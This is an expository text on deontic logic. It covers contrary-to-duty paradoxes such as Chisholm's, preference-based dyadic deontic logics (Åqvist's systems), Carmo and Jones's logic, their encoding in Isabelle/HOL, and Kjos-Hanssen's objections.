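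The same idea resolves Forrester's contradiction. Doe ought not to kill his mother while he can refrain, and the duty to be gentle arises only when he no longer can. The drawback is that whatever is settled counts as obligatory from then on. Loewer and Belzer acknowledge the disturbing result that it now ought to be the case that Hitler murdered millions of people. They reply that this "ought" is only for deciding what to do next, and does not imply that the murders ought to have happened when they were still avoidable. To judge past conduct, they add another operator for what was obligatory at an earlier time.

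*Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won 2021) argues that temporal solutions leave out the most natural reading of the puzzle. Suppose Jones is a firefighter who has missed the last train. He ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, but he still has a duty to go, which he is violating. A logic that considers only what is still possible drops this duty once the violation becomes irreversible. To solve this, Won distinguishes "ought" used to state a rule from "ought" used to judge what to do now.

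An example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot (1996) does not involve the passage of time. The regulations for a holiday cottage require that there be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be one. There is a dog. The rules are all in force at once, and the dog and the sign belong to the same moment, so the duties cannot be separated into earlier and later ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the natural formalisation is inconsistent in many logics that combine time with conditional obligation. The dog's presence now is settled, so the duty to have a sign detaches, but the rule against dogs still yields a duty not to have a sign.

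Other solutions distinguish the actions an agent ought to perform from the circumstances in which the agent performs them. In a 1988 logic by John-Jules Meyer, O applies to actions, and an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state of violation. The conditional duties then concern what is obligatory after Jones has gone or failed to go. In logics of "seeing to it that", every obligation is instead some agent's obligation to bring something about.

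Daniel Rönnedal's 2018 example has no obvious agent. The doors of a car ought to be closed when you are in it. If they are closed, no warning light ought to appear on the instrument panel, and if they are open, a light ought to appear. The doors are open. One could reply that the car's warning system is the agent and ought to see to it that the light comes on, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a warning system can have obligations. The light comes on after the doors should have been closed, so a temporal solution can handle the example even though an agent-based one cannot.

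## Conditional obligation from a ranking of worlds

SDL divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot compare two worlds that both contain a violation. Duties that arise from a violation depend on such comparisons. For example, if Jones stays at home, it is worse for him to announce a visit than to keep quiet. In the late 1960s, Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson replaced SDL's two classes with a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and David Lewis developed a version of this in 1973. In Hansson's version, O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ is true at all the best worlds where φ is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of primitive two-place operator among the most popular solutions to Chisholm's puzzle. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent 2021) surveys the logics based on it.

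The ranking is a relation between worlds, the betterness relation. Write a ≥ b for "a is at least as good as b". World a is strictly better than b, a > b, if a ≥ b but not b ≥ a. A φ-world is a world at which φ is true. Conditional permission and prohibition follow the pattern of the one-place operators:

- P(ψ/φ) = ¬O(¬ψ/φ). Given φ, ψ is permitted if it is true at some best φ-world.
- F(ψ/φ) = O(¬ψ/φ). Given φ, ψ is forbidden if it is true at no best φ-world.

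The one-place operators can be defined from the conditional ones by taking any tautology ⊤ as the condition. Oφ is then O(φ/⊤), Pφ is P(φ/⊤) and Fφ is F(φ/⊤). Since ⊤ is true at every world, Oφ is true if φ is true at the best worlds overall, which play the role of SDL's acceptable worlds.

### Chisholm's puzzle with four worlds

Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". The two sentences have four combinations of truth values, ranked here by a score. Only the order of the scores matters.

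| World | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₃ | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| w₂ | No | No | 2 |
| w₁ | Yes | No | 1 |
| w₀ | No | Yes | 0 |

Chisholm's four sentences come out as follows:

1. Og is true, because w₃ is the best world overall and Jones goes there.
2. O(t/g) is true. The g-worlds are w₃ and w₁, the better one is w₃, and Jones tells his neighbours there.
3. O(¬t/¬g) is true. The ¬g-worlds are w₂ and w₀, the better one is w₂, and Jones does not tell them there.
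4. ¬g is true at w₂ and w₀.

All four sentences are therefore true at w₂, so they are consistent. Factual detachment fails, so the contradiction does not arise. At w₂, both ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) are true, but O¬t is false, since Jones tells his neighbours at w₃. Deontic detachment remains valid. If g is true at all the best worlds overall, those worlds are also the best g-worlds, so whatever is obligatory given g is true at them. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, even at w₂, where he is not coming.

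The inference from O(ψ/φ) to O(ψ/φ ∧ χ), which strengthens the condition, also fails. In the model, O(t/⊤) is true, but adding ¬g to the condition gives O(t/¬g), which is false. In propositional logic, by contrast, φ → ψ always implies (φ ∧ χ) → ψ.

Chisholm's sentences do not determine the order of w₂ and w₁, but other duties depend on it. With the scores above, O(¬g/¬t) is true, so if Jones does not tell his neighbours, he ought not to go. If we swap the two scores, he ought to go even if he does not tell them. The modeller has to decide whether a surprise visit is better than no visit.

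The same method works for other puzzles. In Forrester's gentle murderer, the best worlds are those where Doe does not kill his mother, the next best are those where he kills her gently, and the worst are those where he kills her brutally. On this ranking, he ought not to kill her, and he ought to kill her gently if he kills her, but it does not follow that he ought to kill her gently. In the Good Samaritan, the best worlds are those where no one robs Smith, and the next best are those where someone robs him and Jones helps him. Jones ought to help Smith if someone has robbed him, but it is not the case that someone ought to have robbed him.

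*Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2019) tests a further example, the Reykjavik scenario. You should tell a secret to neither Reagan nor Gorbachev, but if you tell one, you should tell the other, and you do tell Gorbachev. Nitpick found these sentences consistent. A ranking that satisfies them puts worlds where you tell neither first, worlds where you tell both second, and worlds where you tell only one last.

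### Two meanings of "best"

In the Chisholm model any two worlds are comparable, so it is obvious which are best. If some worlds are incomparable, there are two definitions to choose from:

- A φ-world is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every φ-world.
- A φ-world is *maximal* if no φ-world is strictly better.

Every optimal world is maximal, but a maximal world need not be optimal. In the earlier example, you promised Jones that you would meet him and promised Smith that you would not meet Jones. Suppose there are only two worlds: a, where you meet Jones, and b, where you do not. Each world is as good as itself, but neither is as good as the other, because nothing determines which promise matters more.

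Under the maximality rule both worlds are best, so meeting Jones is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Under the optimality rule neither world is best, so every statement is trivially true at all the best worlds. It is therefore obligatory to meet Jones, obligatory not to meet him, and obligatory to rob Smith. If the worlds were equally good, with a ≥ b and b ≥ a, both would be best under either rule.

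The rules agree whenever the ranking is total, meaning that of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other. This may be why deontic logicians have often not distinguished them. According to Parent, Hansson used maximality and Åqvist optimality, while Frank Jackson and Risto Hilpinen wrote of "best" worlds without specifying which they meant.

The maximality rule depends only on which worlds are strictly better than which, so it treats incomparable worlds the same as equally good ones. It therefore assigns the same duties whether someone thinks the two promises are incomparable or equally weighty. The optimality rule distinguishes the two cases, but only by making everything obligatory when the promises are incomparable.

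### When no world is best

Even if all worlds are comparable, a condition may have no best worlds. Suppose you must return a borrowed car by noon, and if you are late, the sooner you return it the better. However soon after noon you return it, you could have returned it sooner and still been late, so no world is best among those where you are late. Every duty conditional on your being late then holds trivially, including duties to return the car within an hour of noon, to return it more than an hour late, and to set fire to it.

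The limit assumption rules this out. Its simplest form, limitedness, requires that if φ is true at some world, there is a best φ-world. For the condition ⊤, this means that there is a best of all possible worlds. Lewis rejected the limit assumption.

The assumption can also fail with only finitely many worlds, if a > b, b > c and c > a. Majority voting can produce such a cycle when three voters rank three options differently. Under one repair that Parent discusses, a is at least as good as c if a chain of such comparisons leads from a to c. All three worlds in the cycle are then equally good, and all are best.

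Lewis's own rule avoids the notion of a best world. Under it, O(ψ/φ) is true if there are no φ-worlds, or if there is a world where φ and ψ are both true and every φ-world at least as good as it is also a ψ-world. For example, every late return at least as good as one half an hour late is itself at most half an hour late, so if you are late, you ought to return the car within an hour after noon. There is no duty to return it more than an hour late. Oddly, the rule still implies that for every length of time, however short, you ought to return the car within that time after noon if you are late. A late return can fulfil any one of these duties, but not all of them.

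The two incomparable promises show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule | Ought you to meet Jones? | Ought you not to meet him? | Ought you to rob Smith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No | No | No |
| Optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Lewis's rule represents a dilemma between the promises without making everything obligatory. Its drawback is that two duties no longer imply a duty to fulfil both. Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to verify that the three rules coincide if the ranking is total, limited and transitive (a ≥ b and b ≥ c imply a ≥ c).

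### Systems E, F and G

Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's idea into a family of axiomatic logics. Besides O(ψ/φ), their language has □φ for "φ is settled", which is true if φ is true at every world, and ◇φ for "φ is possible". The weakest logic, system E, makes no assumptions about the ranking. In addition to propositional logic and the usual principles for □, it has six axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
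|---|---|---|
| COK | O(ψ → χ/φ) → (O(ψ/φ) → O(χ/φ)) | Axiom K holds under any condition |
| Abs | O(ψ/φ) → □O(ψ/φ) | Conditional duties are the same at every world |
| Nec | □ψ → O(ψ/φ) | What is settled is obligatory under any condition |
| Ext | □(φ ↔ χ) → (O(ψ/φ) ↔ O(ψ/χ)) | Conditions true at the same worlds yield the same duties |
| Id | O(φ/φ) | Every condition is obligatory given itself |
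| Sh | O(χ/φ ∧ ψ) → O(ψ → χ/φ) | Part of a condition can move into the duty |

Sh is the least obvious. Suppose that χ is true at all the best worlds where φ and ψ are both true, and let v be a best φ-world. If ψ is false at v, then ψ → χ is trivially true there. If ψ is true at v, then v is also among the best worlds where φ and ψ are both true, because all such worlds are φ-worlds. So χ is true at v, and therefore ψ → χ is too.

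System F adds a conditional version of axiom D:

D*: ◇φ → (O(ψ/φ) → P(ψ/φ)).

According to D*, the obligations that hold given a possible condition do not conflict. The condition must be possible because an impossible one is true in no world, so everything is obligatory given it. D* holds if the ranking is limited.

System G adds a principle named after Wolfgang Spohn:

Sp: (P(ψ/φ) ∧ O(ψ → χ/φ)) → O(χ/φ ∧ ψ).

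Given system E, this is equivalent to a simpler principle, (P(ψ/φ) ∧ O(χ/φ)) → O(χ/φ ∧ ψ), which means that using a permission leaves your other duties unchanged. If hotel guests may bring a dog and ought to leave by ten, then guests who bring a dog ought to leave by ten. We can therefore again strengthen the condition of an obligation wherever the added condition is permitted. This principle does not apply to Jones's staying at home, which is forbidden.

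Logicians later added an intermediate system, F+(CM), whose extra axiom is cautious monotony:

CM: (O(ψ/φ) ∧ O(χ/φ)) → O(χ/φ ∧ ψ).

Here the added condition is a duty, so the axiom means that fulfilling one duty leaves the others in force. Limitedness does not guarantee this. Suppose the only φ-worlds are a, b and c, where a is better than c and c is better than b, but a is not better than b. Then a is the only maximal φ-world. Let ψ be true only at a and b, and χ only at a and c. Both are obligatory given φ, since both are true at a. But if we add ψ to the condition, c is excluded and b becomes maximal too. Since χ is false at b, it is no longer obligatory.

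CM requires a stronger version of the limit assumption, called smoothness. It requires that every φ-world either is a best φ-world or has a best φ-world strictly above it. The theorems of each system are exactly the formulas that hold under all rankings of the following kinds:

| System | Axiom added to the previous system | Ranking, with maximality | Ranking, with optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | Any | Any |
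| F | D* | Limited | Limited |
| F+(CM) | CM | Smooth | Smooth |
| G | Sp | Limited, transitive and total | Limited and transitive |

Parent's *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* settled the first two rows, which Åqvist had left open. Parent's *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic* concluded that the choice between the two rules affects the logic less than one might expect, even for rankings with incomparable worlds.

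The last row differs because limitedness is a stronger requirement under optimality. For any two worlds, it requires the proposition true at only those two to have an optimal world. That world is at least as good as the other, so any two worlds are comparable and the ranking is total. A ranking with incomparable worlds can therefore satisfy the limit assumption only under maximality.

Every non-theorem of system E has a finite countermodel, because the system allows any ranking. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proved that finite countermodels exist for the non-theorems of all four systems. The method takes any countermodel, selects some of its worlds, copies some of these, and arranges them in a new ranking built from simple blocks, such as chains in which each world is better than the next. The number of worlds grows only polynomially with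 the length of the formula, so deciding whether a formula is a theorem is co-NP-complete, like checking for tautologies in propositional logic. For system F, the complexity of this problem had been an open question.

In system E, a cycle can replace an endless series of better worlds. A transitive ranking rules this out, because a cycle of strictly better worlds would make a world better than itself. Under the maximality rule, some formulas are true in infinite models with a transitive ranking but in no finite ones. Parent and Benzmüller discovered this while formalising an argument by Derek Parfit.

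### The definitions in HOL

The embedding of system E keeps the lifted connectives from SDL and replaces the accessibility relation R with a constant r of the same type, *i* ⇒ (*i* ⇒ *bool*). Here r v x means that v is at least as good as x. The two definitions of "best" become functions from propositions to propositions:

opt φ = λv. (φ v ∧ ∀x. (φ x ⟶ r v x))

max φ = λv. (φ v ∧ ∀x. (φ x ⟶ (r x v ⟶ r v x)))

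The first returns true at the φ-worlds that are at least as good as every φ-world. The second returns true at a φ-world v if any φ-world at least as good as v is no better than v. Conditional obligation is then

O(ψ/φ) = λw. ∀v. (opt φ v ⟶ ψ v),

or the same with max. In the Chisholm model, opt (¬g) returns true only at w₂, and t is false there, so O(¬t/¬g) is true.

The variable w does not occur after λw, so O(ψ/φ) has the same truth value at every world, as axiom Abs states. Asserting a conditional duty at the actual world is therefore equivalent to asserting it at all worlds, unlike in SDL. Asserting a fact at the actual world still differs from asserting it at all worlds.

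Benzmüller and colleagues encoded system E with the optimality rule, proved the embedding faithful, and then tested the Chisholm sentences. Nitpick found a model, but it was uninteresting. Jones went in none of its four worlds, and no world was at least as good as itself, so no world was optimal and all three duties held trivially. To get a better model, the researchers required that all four combinations of going and telling occur and that the ranking be limited. They also used Isabelle to confirm that none of the four sentences follows from the other three.

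The two rules also differ when there is only one world and it is not at least as good as itself. That world is maximal, because no world is strictly better, but it is not optimal. Nitpick found such a counterexample to the claim that the rules are equivalent.

### From properties of the ranking to axioms

Parent and Benzmüller used the embedding to study the logics themselves. With the maximality rule, Sledgehammer proved all the axioms of system E, some within milliseconds. Nitpick then found counterexamples to D*, CM and Sp for unrestricted rankings. Once the matching property was assumed, Sledgehammer proved each axiom:

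- D* if the ranking is limited
- CM if it is smooth
- Sp if it is transitive and total.

Nitpick also found three-world counterexamples to Sp for rankings that are only transitive and for rankings that are only total. Under the optimality rule, transitivity alone was enough for Sp. Under Lewis's rule, D* requires totality, Sp requires transitivity, and COK and CM each require both.

Isabelle checks the whole file in less than two minutes on a laptop-class processor. Nitpick finds 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds, and most of the remaining time goes to proofs. Parent and Benzmüller found Nitpick's output more informative than Sledgehammer's, because Nitpick gives the full countermodel, while Sledgehammer lists the facts used in a proof without showing the argument.

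For SDL, Isabelle had proved that seriality and D imply each other. Here it proved only the direction from property to axiom. When Parent and Benzmüller assumed an axiom and tried to derive the property, Nitpick found countermodels under both the maximality and the optimality rule. In one of them, a cycle of strictly better worlds makes smoothness fail, but CM holds because its premises are false.

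Parent and Benzmüller explain that they worked with individual models, in which φ, ψ and χ stand for particular propositions. An axiom can hold for these propositions and fail for others. In the proof about seriality, by contrast, D had to hold for every proposition. HOL can express the same requirement for D*, and the converse is then easy to prove. If some possible φ had no best worlds, both ψ and ¬ψ would be obligatory given φ, contrary to D*. This probably explains why Benzmüller and colleagues reported in 2019 that limitedness and D* are equivalent.

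The same approach works for CM under the maximality rule:

1. Suppose smoothness fails, so that some φ-world x is not best and no best φ-world is strictly better than x.
2. Let χ be true at exactly the best φ-worlds, and let ψ be true at those worlds and at x.
3. Both ψ and χ are obligatory given φ.
4. Among the worlds where φ and ψ are both true, nothing is strictly better than x, so x is one of the best.
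5. χ is false at x, so it is not obligatory given φ ∧ ψ, and CM fails.

No such argument can recover totality under the maximality rule. Making all incomparable worlds equally good makes the ranking total, but the same worlds remain strictly better than the same others. All duties therefore stay the same, and the same axioms about duties hold before and after the change. For the same reason, totality by itself adds no theorems. Totality and transitivity together do add Sp, because this change can destroy transitivity.

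### Objections

Ranking the worlds does not solve Ross's paradox. If ψ → χ is a theorem, then Nec gives O(ψ → χ/φ), and COK gives O(ψ/φ) → O(χ/φ). So RM still holds for what is obligatory under any fixed condition. Id also has odd results, such as that Doe ought to kill his mother given that he kills her. This is harmless if it means only that he kills her at the best worlds where he kills her, but it is implausible as moral advice.

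A ranking by goodness alone treats exceptions to a duty as violations, even though the failure of strengthening the condition seems to suit duties that have exceptions. Suppose that you ought to return a borrowed weapon, Or, and that you ought not to return it if its owner has gone mad, O(¬r/m). By Sh, the second duty implies O(m → ¬r). Together with Or, this yields O¬m, so it ought to be the case that the owner is not mad. The owner's madness would then be a violation, although it only creates an exception to your duty.

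Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic obligations*, agree with earlier work that treating exceptions adequately requires a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026) develops a logic with this second ranking. It assumes that people who state a conditional duty usually presume that things are as normal as possible, so exceptional worlds do not affect whether the duty holds. A duty to return the weapon then need not imply anything about the owner's sanity.

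A further objection is that Åqvist's systems use a single ranking for all worlds. David Makinson pointed out that one may want the ranking to vary from world to world. If you promise to visit a friend, you acquire a duty you would not otherwise have. But in Åqvist's systems a duty holds either at every world or at none, so one has to write the promise into the condition. Statements about duties within duties also become redundant in system G, because every formula with one operator inside another is equivalent to a formula without such nesting (Belanyek, Grossi and van der Hoek 2017, *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic*).

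The remedy in HOL is to give r a third argument, so that r w v x means that v is at least as good as x from the standpoint of w. Abs then no longer holds, and the logic needs different axioms.

The most persistent objection is that factual detachment fails. A partial answer is that the restricted version, □φ ∧ O(ψ/φ) → Oψ, is valid, because if φ is true at every world, the best φ-worlds are the best worlds.

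But □φ is a very strong condition here, because φ must be true at every world in the model. To make it settled that Jones stays at home, we have to delete w₁ and w₃. He then ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, as we wanted, but he no longer has a duty to go. The temporal solutions had the same drawback. To express both the duty he violated and the duty he now has, a logic must keep the lost possibilities in the model and distinguish them from those still open.

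## Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic that assigns two sets of worlds to each world w. The set av(w) contains the worlds that are still open given what is settled at w. The set pv(w) also contains worlds that were once possible but no longer are. If it is settled that Jones stays at home, the worlds where he goes are missing from av(w) but remain in pv(w), so the logic can still express the duty he violated.

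In the model, av(w) is never empty, av(w) is a subset of pv(w), and w belongs to pv(w). Oddly, w does not have to belong to av(w), so something can be settled at a world but false there.

The model has a function ob instead of a ranking. For any set of worlds X, which Carmo and Jones call a context, ob(X) is the set of propositions that are obligatory in X. The function resembles the neighbourhood function N, but it assigns obligations to a context rather than to a single world.

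### The five conditions on ob

Carmo and Jones revised their conditions several times between 1997 and 2022. The Isabelle encodings follow the version of 2013, where X, Y and Z are any sets of worlds:

| | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | ∅ ∉ ob(X) | Nothing impossible is obligatory |
| (b) | If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X) | Propositions true at the same worlds of a context have the same status there |
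| (c) | If β is a non-empty subset of ob(X), and some world in X belongs to every member of β, then ⋂β ∈ ob(X) | Duties that one can fulfil together add up to a single duty |
| (d) | If Y ⊆ X, Y ∈ ob(X) and X ⊆ Z, then (Z \ X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z) | A duty to do Y in a narrow context X is a duty to do "Y if X" in a wider one |
| (e) | If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y) | A duty persists in any narrower context where one can still fulfil it |

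(Z \ X is the set of worlds in Z but not in X, and ⋂β is the set of worlds that belong to every member of β.)

Together, (a) and (b) imply that nothing is obligatory in the empty context, whereas in system E an impossible condition makes everything obligatory. Condition (c) does not apply to duties that exclude each other, so both φ and ¬φ may be obligatory in the same context. Condition (d) is Åqvist's axiom Sh stated in terms of sets. Condition (e) has no counterpart in Åqvist's systems. Under (e), a duty still holds under any further condition compatible with fulfilling it, whereas system G guarantees this only if the further condition is permitted.

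### Conditional, actual and ideal obligation

The logic has three obligation operators. W is the set of all worlds, and each formula also stands for the set of worlds where it is true.

- O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ ∈ ob(φ).
- Oₐφ, *actual* obligation, is true at w if φ ∈ ob(av(w)) and φ is false at some world in av(w).
- Oₚφ, *ideal* or *primary* obligation, is true at w if φ ∈ ob(pv(w)) and φ is false at some world in pv(w).

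Two operators express what is settled. □ₐφ is true at w if φ is true at every world in av(w), and □ₚφ is true at w if φ is true at every world in pv(w).

The last two obligation operators require that a violation be possible. Without this requirement, tautologies would be obligatory wherever anything is:

1. Suppose Y ∈ ob(X). By (b), we can ignore the worlds of Y outside X, so let Y ⊆ X.
2. By (a), Y is not empty, so Y ∈ ob(Y) by (e).
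3. By (d), (X \ Y) ∪ Y ∈ ob(X), and this set is X itself.
4. By (b), every proposition true throughout X is in ob(X), including every tautology.

Conditional obligation has no such requirement, so O(⊤/φ) can be true. But Oₐ⊤ and Oₚ⊤ are always false, as von Wright wanted in 1951. The requirement also avoids a drawback of Loewer and Belzer's temporal logic, in which whatever is settled counts as obligatory. Once Jones can no longer go, he has no actual obligation to stay at home, because he cannot do otherwise.

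Permission and prohibition have no operators of their own, but we can define them from each kind of obligation in the usual way. For example, Pₐφ is ¬Oₐ¬φ and Fₐφ is Oₐ¬φ. These definitions sometimes give strange results. Since Oₐ⊤ is false, Pₐ⊥ is true, so a contradiction is permitted. We can avoid this by making Pₐφ also require that φ be true at some open world. Something can also be obligatory without being permitted, since duties can conflict.

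### Jones after the last train

The ranking of Chisholm's example has four worlds. Jones goes at w₃ and w₁, and he tells his neighbours he is coming at w₃ and w₀. Suppose he is at w₂, where he neither goes nor tells them, and that he can no longer go but can still telephone. Then av(w₂) is {w₂, w₀}, and pv(w₂) contains all four worlds. The norms are O(g/⊤), O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g).

1. By the third norm, ¬t ∈ ob(¬g).
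2. Jones stays at home at every world in av(w₂), and at w₂ he does not tell, so ¬t ∈ ob(av(w₂)) by (e).
3. He could still violate this duty, since he tells at w₀. So Oₐ¬t is true.
4. By the first norm, g ∈ ob(W). Since pv(w₂) is W and he does not go at w₂, Oₚg is true.
5. Oₐg is false, because he goes at no world in av(w₂).

As things are, Jones therefore ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and he is still violating an ideal duty to go. The two duties do not combine into a duty to turn up unannounced, because the logic expresses them with different operators.

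Steps 1 to 3 are an instance of restricted factual detachment:

O(ψ/φ) ∧ □ₐφ ∧ ◇ₐψ ∧ ◇ₐ¬ψ → Oₐψ,

where ◇ₐψ means that ψ is true at some open world. The ranking approach validates a similar principle, but there "settled" means true at every world in the model, so the violated duty disappears. Here what is settled depends on the world.

Deontic detachment also holds with a restriction. If Oₐg and O(t/g) are true and Jones can still both go and tell, conditions (c), (d) and (e) give Oₐ(g ∧ t). So before he misses the train, he ought both to go and to tell, and afterwards he ought not to tell. The same reasoning with pv gives him an ideal duty to tell even after he misses the train.

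### The definitions in HOL

The embedding by Benzmüller and colleagues needs three constants. av and pv have the type *i* ⇒ σ, like the accessibility relation of SDL, and ob has the type σ ⇒ (σ ⇒ *bool*). In ob X Y, the context comes first. The operators become

O(ψ/φ) = λw. ob φ ψ

Oₐφ = λw. (ob (av w) φ ∧ ∃v. (av w v ∧ ¬(φ v)))

Oₚφ = λw. (ob (pv w) φ ∧ ∃v. (pv w v ∧ ¬(φ v))).

As in system E, a conditional duty holds either at every world or at none.

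The conditions on av, pv and ob become eight axioms. Most of them quantify over propositions, but (c) goes one level higher, because β is a set of propositions and therefore a set of sets of worlds. HOL has variables of this type, σ ⇒ *bool*, so the condition can stand as it is:

∀β X. (((∃Z. β Z) ∧ (∀Z. (β Z ⟶ ob X Z)) ∧ (∃v. (X v ∧ (⋂β) v))) ⟶ ob X (⋂β)),

where ⋂β is λw. ∀Z. (β Z ⟶ Z w).

Nitpick can find models of the logic's eight axioms, which matters because eight axioms leave more room for error than SDL's single one. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, in *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, describe the encoding as the first theorem prover for this logic. In the LogiKEy workbench, Benzmüller and colleagues also used Isabelle's tools to verify lemmas that Carmo and Jones had proved by hand.

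For Chisholm's sentences, Nitpick found a model with two worlds. At i₁ Jones goes and tells, and at i₂, the current world, he does neither. The function ob is as follows:

| Context | Obligatory propositions |
|---|---|
| {i₁, i₂} | {i₁} and {i₁, i₂} |
| {i₁} | {i₁} and {i₁, i₂} |
| {i₂} | {i₂} and {i₁, i₂} |
| ∅ | None |

All three norms are true, but the model uses only the conditional operator. It cannot give Jones an actual obligation not to tell, because it has no world where he stays at home and tells, so he could not violate that obligation.

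### The data protection example

Benzmüller and Parent compared this logic with SDL on the four data protection premises: data must be processed lawfully; if they are, they must be kept; if they are not, they must be erased; and they have been processed unlawfully. To switch logics, they changed only the file that Isabelle imports and left the premises as they were. In the new file, the one-place operator Oφ stands for O(φ/⊤).

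| Question | SDL | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Do the premises have a model? | No | Yes |
| Is there a duty to erase the data? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a duty not to erase them? | Yes | No |
| Is there a duty to kill the boss? | Yes | No |

In SDL, the last three answers follow from the contradiction. With Carmo and Jones's logic, the provers derived the duty to erase the data and failed to derive "False". Nitpick found countermodels to the other two duties. The model of the premises also shows that the SDL result does not come from asserting the violation at all worlds. If the violation were asserted at all worlds, lawful processing would be impossible, and condition (a) would rule out a duty to process lawfully.

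A later version of the example has variables for people and data. In it, Peter is a European, the regulation protects his data, and somebody has processed them unlawfully. The unrelated question is now whether there is a duty to kill Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues report that in SDL, Metis used axiom D to derive "False" within a few milliseconds. They then rewrote the norms as conditional obligations in system E, such as a duty to erase data given that the regulation protects them and they were processed unlawfully. Nitpick found a model of these premises and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The workbench contains the same example in Carmo and Jones's logic, again without a contradiction.

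### Kjos-Hanssen's objection

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that conditions (b), (d) and (e) have an absurd consequence. Applied to Jones, the proof runs as follows:

1. g ∈ ob(W), since Jones ought to go.
2. g ∈ ob(g ∨ ¬t) by (e), since this is a narrower context in which he can still go.
3. g ∨ t ∈ ob(W) by (d). The worlds outside g ∨ ¬t are those where he stays at home and tells, and adding them to g gives g ∨ t.
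4. g ∨ t ∈ ob(¬g) by (e), since he can tell without going.
5. t ∈ ob(¬g) by (b), since g ∨ t and t are true at the same worlds where he does not go.

So if Jones ought to go, then given that he does not go, he ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The proof does not depend on what t means, so it works for any proposition compatible with his staying at home.

The first three steps are Ross's inference. Defenders of SDL can call this inference harmless because burning the letter still violates the duty to post it. Condition (e) removes this defence, because once you have failed to post the letter, the duty to post or burn it remains, and you can fulfil that duty only by burning the letter.

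Replacing t with ¬t in the same proof yields O(¬t/¬g), so Chisholm's third sentence follows from his first and the formalisation fails the test of independence. The solution for Jones at w₂ also fails, because he has an actual obligation to tell his neighbours as well as one not to tell them. Nitpick's two-world model avoids this only because it has a single world where Jones stays at home.

The data protection results look weaker as well. Let l be "the data are processed lawfully", e "the data are erased" and k "someone kills the boss". We write the duty to keep lawfully processed data as O(l → ¬e), the form that leads to the contradiction in SDL. Suppose we also assume two harmless premises, that it is possible for data to be lawfully processed and kept, and that it is possible for someone to kill the boss.

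1. e ∈ ob(W), from the violation and the norm about erasing.
2. l ∧ ¬e ∈ ob(W), by (c) from the other two norms.
3. ¬e ∈ ob(W), by Ross's inference, since l ∧ ¬e entails ¬e.
4. e ∨ k ∈ ob(W) and ¬e ∨ k ∈ ob(W), by Ross's inference again.
5. k ∈ ob(W), by (c), since both disjunctions are true only where k is.

The duty to kill the boss follows again. Nitpick could refute it only because the original premises leave open whether such a killing is possible. Writing the norms as conditional obligations avoids this proof, but Kjos-Hanssen's theorem still implies that if the data have been processed unlawfully, someone ought to kill the boss, provided that the unlawful processing and the killing can happen together.

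### Replies and revised conditions

Carmo and Jones's first paper on the logic, published in 1997, proposed (a) to (d), with a stronger (c) that also combined incompatible duties, and suggested adding (e). Kjos-Hanssen had already given a counterexample to this suggestion in *Models of the Chisholm set* (1996), a term paper at the University of Oslo. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 that the problem was (c), and restricted it to duties that one can fulfil together. This answered the counterexample, but the five-step proof does not use (c). According to Kjos-Hanssen, Carmo and Jones had noticed that (b), (d) and (e) might cause trouble together, but they kept all three in 2013. Gabbay and Schlechta proposed their own simplifications and repairs in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010).

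With the stronger (c), the conditions leave almost no models. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proved that if there are finitely many worlds, only three cases remain:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- Only what is true throughout a context is obligatory there.
- There is one forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it.

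At most one world can violate a given duty. Suppose two worlds, a and b, both did. By the argument above, {a} and {b} would both be obligatory given a violation. The stronger condition (c) would then make their intersection obligatory, but that intersection is empty, which contradicts condition (a). Nitpick's two-world model is an example of the third case, with i₂ as the forbidden world.

Carmo and Jones published another version as *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Two further conditions appear in Kjos-Hanssen's list for this version:

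- (f) If X ∈ ob(Y) and X ∈ ob(Z), then X ∈ ob(Y ∪ Z).
- (g) If Y ∈ ob(X), Z ∈ ob(Y) and X ∩ Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Y ∩ Z ∈ ob(X).

The second is a form of deontic detachment. The first causes a new problem. Suppose James is taking an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. Given that he gets A or B, it ought to be A, and given that he gets C or D, it ought to be C.

1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A or C, by (b).
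2. Given C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (b).
3. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (f).
4. Given B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (e), since C is still possible.
5. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C, by (b).

So if James misses the top grade but does not fail, he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B. This proof does not use (d), so giving up (d) while keeping (b), (e) and (f) does not avoid this conclusion.

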